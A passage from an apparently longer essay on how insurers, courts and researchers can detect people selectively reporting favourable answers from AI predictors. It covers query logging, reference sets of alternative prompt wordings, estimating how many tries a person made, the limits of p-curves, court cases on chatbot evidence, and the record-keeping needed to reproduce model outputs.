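The owner may have good reasons to keep her queries private. The queries could reveal a planned sale, a dispute with a contractor or a weakness a saboteur could use. If her lawyers wrote them, they might reveal a legal strategy, the concern that prevailed in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. *Audit Trails for Accountability* does not address confidentiality in its prototype and advises anyone logging sensitive material to add encryption and access controls.

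With a Merkle tree, the host can publish the root without publishing any query. Hashes alone don't fully hide short entries, because an outsider who guesses a query can hash the guess and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

The host can also delete the text and keep only the hash. A billion hashes would fit in 32 GB, so a host could keep them, with their serial numbers, for decades. The owner would keep her own copy of each query and its random value, and could later prove that they matched the log. If she claimed to have lost them, the number of queries would still be on record. But the host would have to decide which queries were related before deleting the text, because hashes don't show what a query was about.

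Publishing only the number of queries protects most of what the owner wants to hide. A count of one would be very useful to an honest owner, subject to the problem of rehearsal. A count of forty is harder to interpret, because she might have asked forty versions of one question or separate questions about the gates, the foundations and the risk of an earthquake. The count can also be sensitive, since a sudden burst of queries about a company could reveal a takeover bid.

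The gateway could add a summary of the answers to the receipt without disclosing the owner's wordings. The receipt might show that the reported 7 per cent was the lowest of forty related answers, whose median was 12 per cent. This would tell the insurer nearly everything it needed to know about the search. The summary would be misleading if it mixed the chance of an emergency repair with the chance of a collapse, so the gateway would again need a good rule for deciding which queries belong together. An independent auditor could read the queries in confidence and make that judgement, but this would cost far more than the queries themselves.

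Disclosure also affects how people use the predictor. An engineer who usefully tries several wordings to see whether an answer is stable will have a higher query count on her receipt than a colleague who accepts the first answer. If insurers charge more for high counts, she will have a reason to stop checking or to check on another model.

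## Detecting selective reporting by asking the model again

An insurer that doubts the dam owner's 7 per cent learns little by repeating her query, because it will get 7 per cent again. Thomas and colleagues describe the same problem in research that uses language models to label data. A reader who reruns the reported prompt on the reported model "may obtain similar outputs", so the finding can look reproducible even if the researcher chose the prompt for its result.

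The insurer therefore needs a reference set of other reasonable wordings of the same question, with the same documents attached, to see where her answer falls among the others. If 7 per cent was the lowest of forty answers, and the insurer runs 199 wordings of its own, it can expect about 194 of them to return a higher figure. The 199 runs would cost about $52 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, even with lengthy reasoning.

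A critic who reruns the red-shirt study's 18 analyses has a harder task than the insurer, because all 18 use data from the same 124 women and may share the same chance pattern. The critic would need new volunteers to rule that out, while the insurer needs only more queries.

### Locating an answer in the reference set

Let u be the share of reference answers that are less favourable to the person reporting. The owner wants a low figure, so if three-quarters of the reference answers are higher than hers, u is 0.75 and her answer is at the 75th percentile of favourability. For a buyer who wants a high figure, the insurer would count the lower answers instead.

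If she picks one reasonable wording without regard to the answer, and the wordings in the reference set are of the same kind, her answer is equally likely to have any rank among the reference answers. So u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 however widely the answers vary, and the insurer doesn't have to assume that they follow a normal curve.

If she instead tries n wordings and reports the best, the reported answer is at or below a given percentile u only if all n answers are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. Its mean is n/(n + 1), so the best of three answers is on average at the 75th percentile, and the best of 20 at about the 95th.

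With m reports from the same person, the insurer can estimate n. The log-likelihood of the percentiles u₁ to uₘ is m ln n + (n − 1) Σ ln uᵢ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the most likely value:

n = −m / Σ ln uᵢ

This estimates how many random tries it would take to get equally favourable answers. If the owner searched systematically rather than at random, the estimate can be much higher than the number of queries she made.

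The insurer also needs rules for ties, extreme results and unusable answers. Predictors often return round numbers, so several reference answers may tie with the reported one, and the insurer can reasonably count half of them as less favourable. If the reported answer is more favourable than every reference answer, u is 1, its logarithm is zero and a single report gives an infinite estimate. With 199 wordings, the insurer can avoid this by setting u to (k + ½)/200, where k is the number of less favourable answers. Some wordings may get no usable answer. Thomas and colleagues reran each unusable query once, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded a model's results if more than half were unusable.

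### One report and twelve reports

Suppose the insurer has a single report at the 95th percentile. The formula gives an estimate of 19.5 tries, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 to 72, so the owner may have asked only once. An insurer that receives 200 honest reports a year should expect about ten to be at least this favourable.

The report does provide some evidence. A result at the 95th percentile is about 7.5 times as likely from someone who reports the best of 20 answers as from someone who asks once. If the insurer believed beforehand that one owner in 100 did this and the rest were honest, it should now put the chance at about 7 per cent. That might justify asking her for more information, but not accusing her.

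Now suppose a company owns twelve dams and sends a report on each. The insurer builds a reference set for every dam and finds these percentiles:

0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.59, 0.50, 0.40

Few of these percentiles would attract attention alone, but their average is 0.75. Under honest choice, a single percentile has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289, and the average of twelve has a standard error of 1/12, or 0.083. The company's average is three standard errors above the expected 0.5. Honest choice would produce an average this high about once in 1,000 times. The formula gives an estimate of 3.1 tries per report, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.1.

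The number of reports needed depends on how hard the person searches. The last column shows how many reports are needed for the expected average to be three standard errors above 0.5.

| Tries per report | Average percentile | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 27 |
| 3 | 75th | 12 |
| 5 | 83rd | 7 |
| 20 | 95th | 4 |

These figures assume that the company chose each wording separately. If it used one template for all twelve dams, and that template happens to produce low answers, the insurer may learn little more from twelve reports than from one. The test can show that the answers lean in the company's favour but not that anybody searched for them, because the company may have used the same template for years without trying another.

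### Leaderboard scores and their alternatives

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen made this kind of comparison for embedding models. For each model and task, they checked where the public leaderboard score fell among the scores from their alternative prompts. For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen conclude that developers commonly select favourable prompts.

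That conclusion is plausible, but they had only six models and 11 datasets. If a developer chose prompts without regard to the scores, its model would still beat the median on at least eight of 11 tasks about 11 per cent of the time. Some published scores were also unusually low. The three BGE models used a search instruction, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", as their default prompt for every task, and they did badly on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of tweets.

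Qwen3's published score on MIRACL, a search task, was near the top of its range. Its default prompt asked for Wikipedia passages that answer a question, which accurately describes the task. The percentile would be the same whether the developer tried many prompts and kept the best or simply wrote a good one.

### Innocent high percentiles and guilty low ones

A more accurate wording can therefore look as if it was chosen for its favourable answer. When the KaLM model had to identify Amazon reviews describing something that didn't happen, its best prompt named the task and scored 0.958. Its worst, "Assign a category to this text", scored 0.808. An owner might likewise tell the predictor to start from the repair records of comparable dams, and get a lower answer because the instruction improves the forecast. The insurer could check this by testing her wording and the reference wordings on past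 cases with known outcomes. If hers is more accurate, the insurer should probably adopt it.

The insurer has to choose the reference set too, and it has its own interest in the result. Suppose reasonable wordings typically return 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, but the insurer's set is centred on 12 per cent. An honest owner's percentile will then average 0.61 instead of 0.5. After about 58 reports, her average would be three standard errors above 0.5. More reports make a false accusation more likely, because they don't correct the error in the reference set.

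Both sides could agree on a rule for generating the set before the owner reports anything. They could also test the set against questions written by people with no stake in the answer. If thirty engineers each write one question about a different dam, their percentiles should average about 0.5, and an average of 0.65 would suggest that the set is slanted. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compared their machine-written prompts with prompts that people wrote for the BGE models, and found that the two usually gave similar scores. Their check on whether prompts were reasonable was less demanding, as one of the two researchers judged 100 of the machine-written prompts and accepted all of them.

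A careful owner can avoid reporting extreme answers. Under the same assumptions, an answer at the 75th percentile is 7.3 per cent, well below the typical 10, and no insurer would find one such report remarkable. Twelve such reports would reveal the selection, but she could report favourable answers for the three most valuable dams and unfavourable ones for dams she hardly needs to insure. Her average could then be 0.5. An insurer can guard against this by also testing the most valuable dams separately, provided it decides how to group the dams before it sees the percentiles.

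The reference set should leave out wordings that change what the predictor takes as given. Like the other remedies that vary only the wording, it can't reveal a missing seepage report.

### Why p-curves and funnel plots don't carry over

The p-curve is one tool for detecting selective reporting from published results alone. It uses the distribution of significant p-values across a group of studies. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) explain the reasoning in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*. If there are no real effects, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce more values near 0, while p-hacking may produce more just below 0.05. The original 2014 test divides each significant p-value by 0.05 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, then adds up the logarithms of the results. The estimate of n uses the same kind of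 sum.

The p-curve is bad at detecting someone who reports the best of several tests. In a 2015 critique cited by Morey and Davis-Stober, Ulrich and Miller argued that the original tests miss researchers who report only their smallest p-value. If there is no effect, the smallest of n independent p-values has the density n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 0. With 20 tests, about 62 per cent of the significant results would be below 0.025, compared with 50 per cent without selection. A real effect also produces an excess of small values. A reference set avoids this confusion because, if a dam really is safe, all the answers should be lower together, and the percentile of an honest answer should stay the same on average.

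Morey and Davis-Stober advise against using the p-curve tests at all. They show that some versions are extremely sensitive to individual values, and that stronger evidence can give a weaker result. They examined the p-curves in 186 papers that cited the 2015 version of the method. About 84 per cent supported the studies they analysed, and only 4 per cent clearly counted against them. Two p-curve analyses of "power posing", the claim that an expansive posture changes people's hormones and behaviour, reached opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of 34 and 55 studies.

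Uri Simonsohn, one of the method's inventors, largely accepts that the p-curve can have the flaws they describe, but in *P-curve works in practice* (2025) he disputes that these flaws matter in practice. Erik (2026) says in *concerns about the z curve method*, a post on Gelman's blog, that z-curve, a rival method, has similar problems.

These methods are uninformative for some data sets. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) abandoned its p-curve analysis as "structurally uninformative". Some of the studies it covered used commercial learning platforms with millions of observations, and with that much data researchers don't need p-hacking to reach statistical significance. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows more generally that selective reporting can leave no detectable trace in published test statistics, and warns against treating their smooth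 distribution as evidence of honesty.

The estimate of n has a weakness like the one Morey and Davis-Stober criticise, because a single low percentile can dominate a sum of logarithms. If the company's lowest percentile were 0.02 instead of 0.40, the estimate would fall from 3.1 tries to 1.8. The average would fall only from 0.75 to 0.72, which is still 2.6 standard errors above 0.5. An insurer should therefore look at the estimate, the average and the individual percentiles.

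A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision, which depends largely on sample size. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, one side of the funnel will have a gap. A gap can also have other causes, for example when small trials recruit sicker patients who benefit more from a treatment. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) cites a refinement that adds contours to the plot to help distinguish publication bias from these other causes.

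Neither tool would work on the owner's 7 per cent, which has no p-value and no sample size.

### An expert who couldn't recall his prompt

An auditor can't repeat a query if nobody kept a record of it. *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) is a ruling in a dispute over a New York family trust whose trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas until 2022. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained by selling the property in 2004 and investing the money in an index fund. He checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, but at the hearing he couldn't recall what he had asked it or say what sources it had used.

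Schopf, the judge, tried his own query on three court computers, asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in the same fund at the end of 2004 would be worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3 per cent, but Schopf thought any variation was reason to doubt Copilot's reliability. He had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that a court should first hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

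The court's three answers came from one wording, so they show only how much Copilot varied between runs. Schopf noted that his first figure differed from Ranson's, but without the original prompt nobody could tell whether the difference came from random variation, different wording or different assumptions. The question also had a correct answer, which a spreadsheet could have given. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, argues that courts need no special rule for AI here. An expert would probably have to disclose a spreadsheet so that the other side could check the numbers, and the same goes for chatbot queries.

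### A judge who asked thirty times

Another judge, Kevin Newsom, kept much better records in *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024), where a federal appeals court upheld a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The sentence depended on whether the robber had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom agreed that precedent settled the case, but wrote separately about what chatbots gave as the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

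Newsom asked Claude the same question twice and was unsettled to get slightly different answers. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, starting a new chat every time, and published all thirty answers. They varied in length and examples but consistently described physical force, a device or a barrier. He concluded that the variation was harmless and perhaps useful, because thirty people wouldn't give identical definitions either.

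Newsom's thirty queries all used the same wording, so they show that the answer was stable when he repeated the question, but not whether a different question would have changed it. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this with Ministral 8B, a small model with public weights. Newsom's wording produced an answer much like the one he got. When they instead asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase in ordinary English, the model listed six, including feeling held back emotionally or psychologically.

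They also revisited an earlier case in which Newsom had asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Ministral's answer was a qualified yes, but adding "If not, what would you call it?" changed the answer to no.

These examples show that a small rewording can reverse an answer, but not how often it does. Waldon and colleagues, who call the exercise a proof of concept, used one small model with one random seed and searched for wordings that would change the result. Their question about "kinds of meanings" also presupposes that there are several, so Newsom could fairly object that it isn't the same question. A reference set of 100 wordings, written by someone with no view on the case, would show whether his answer was typical.

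Even with a single wording, a few repeats can miss some kinds of answer. Waldon and colleagues report that Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. In 68 cases the answer was a plain yes, in 18 it was that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it was that it depended on certain conditions. At those rates, someone who asked ten times would have a 22 per cent chance of missing the last kind of answer.

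### Why identical queries give different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the probability of drawing token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the token's score.

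Suppose the predictor has a 60 per cent chance of answering "12" and a 40 per cent chance of answering "7" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the chances become 88 and 12 per cent. At zero, the predictor always answers "12". An owner who wants a 7 can get one at a temperature of 1 by repeating her query a few times.

The random draws come from a sequence of numbers set by a starting value called the seed. Fixing the seed repeats the sequence, so the same query should give the same answer, apart from the rounding differences between runs on graphics chips. Chat services often don't let users set the seed or the temperature. Newsom couldn't adjust the temperature in the free versions he used. One of his law clerks repeated the question at a temperature of zero through a paid service, however, and got much the same definition.

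Two queries that look identical may also contain different text. Chat services add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and can change them without notice. The input also includes earlier messages in the chat. Newsom realised afterwards that he had asked Claude his second question in the same chat as the first, which may have affected the answer. When Waldon and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT also shared history between chats by default. A company may also replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name.

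The model's answers vary randomly between runs, and the owner reported the answer from one run, so the insurer should run each reference wording only once. If it averages twenty runs of each wording, the reference answers will vary less than single answers do, and an honest report will fall near one end or the other too often. The insurer can also run the owner's exact query 200 times and compare her answer with the results. If her wording returns 12 per cent on average with a standard deviation of two points, and she reported 8, she was either lucky or kept repeating the query until she got a low answer. The reference set alone wouldn't distinguish either of these from a favourable wording.

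### What to keep before a model is withdrawn

To repeat a query years later, an auditor needs the same model and everything that shaped its input and output. Version names are often too vague. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen instead give an eight-character revision code for each of their six models and the version of the testing software. Waldon and colleagues recommend recording the full exchange, the settings, the maximum length of the answer and how much earlier conversation the model could use. The length limit can matter because a short one may lead the model to give a simple answer rather than one with several qualifications. For queries sent by a program, they also recommend keeping the code, its library versions and the hardware details. Thomas and colleagues add whether the model received items singly or in batches, and the rules for turning its text into a usable answer.

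None of this helps if the model is no longer available, and companies regularly retire old models. Waldon and colleagues object that an opponent can't question a closed model further if nobody can reproduce its answers, so they recommend open models. A predictor's makers could also deposit its weights and the software that runs them with an independent archive, which would answer auditors' queries without releasing the weights.

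A newer model is a poor substitute, since an answer at the 97th percentile on the committed predictor might be at the 60th on its successor. In their preregistration template, Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to decide in advance what they will do if a model is withdrawn, and an insurance contract could also specify this in advance.

The insurer can also run the reference set as soon as the owner's report arrives, and store the answers with the exact wordings and settings. If the dam fails four years later and the host has withdrawn the predictor by then, the insurer can still show where the owner's answer fell among them.
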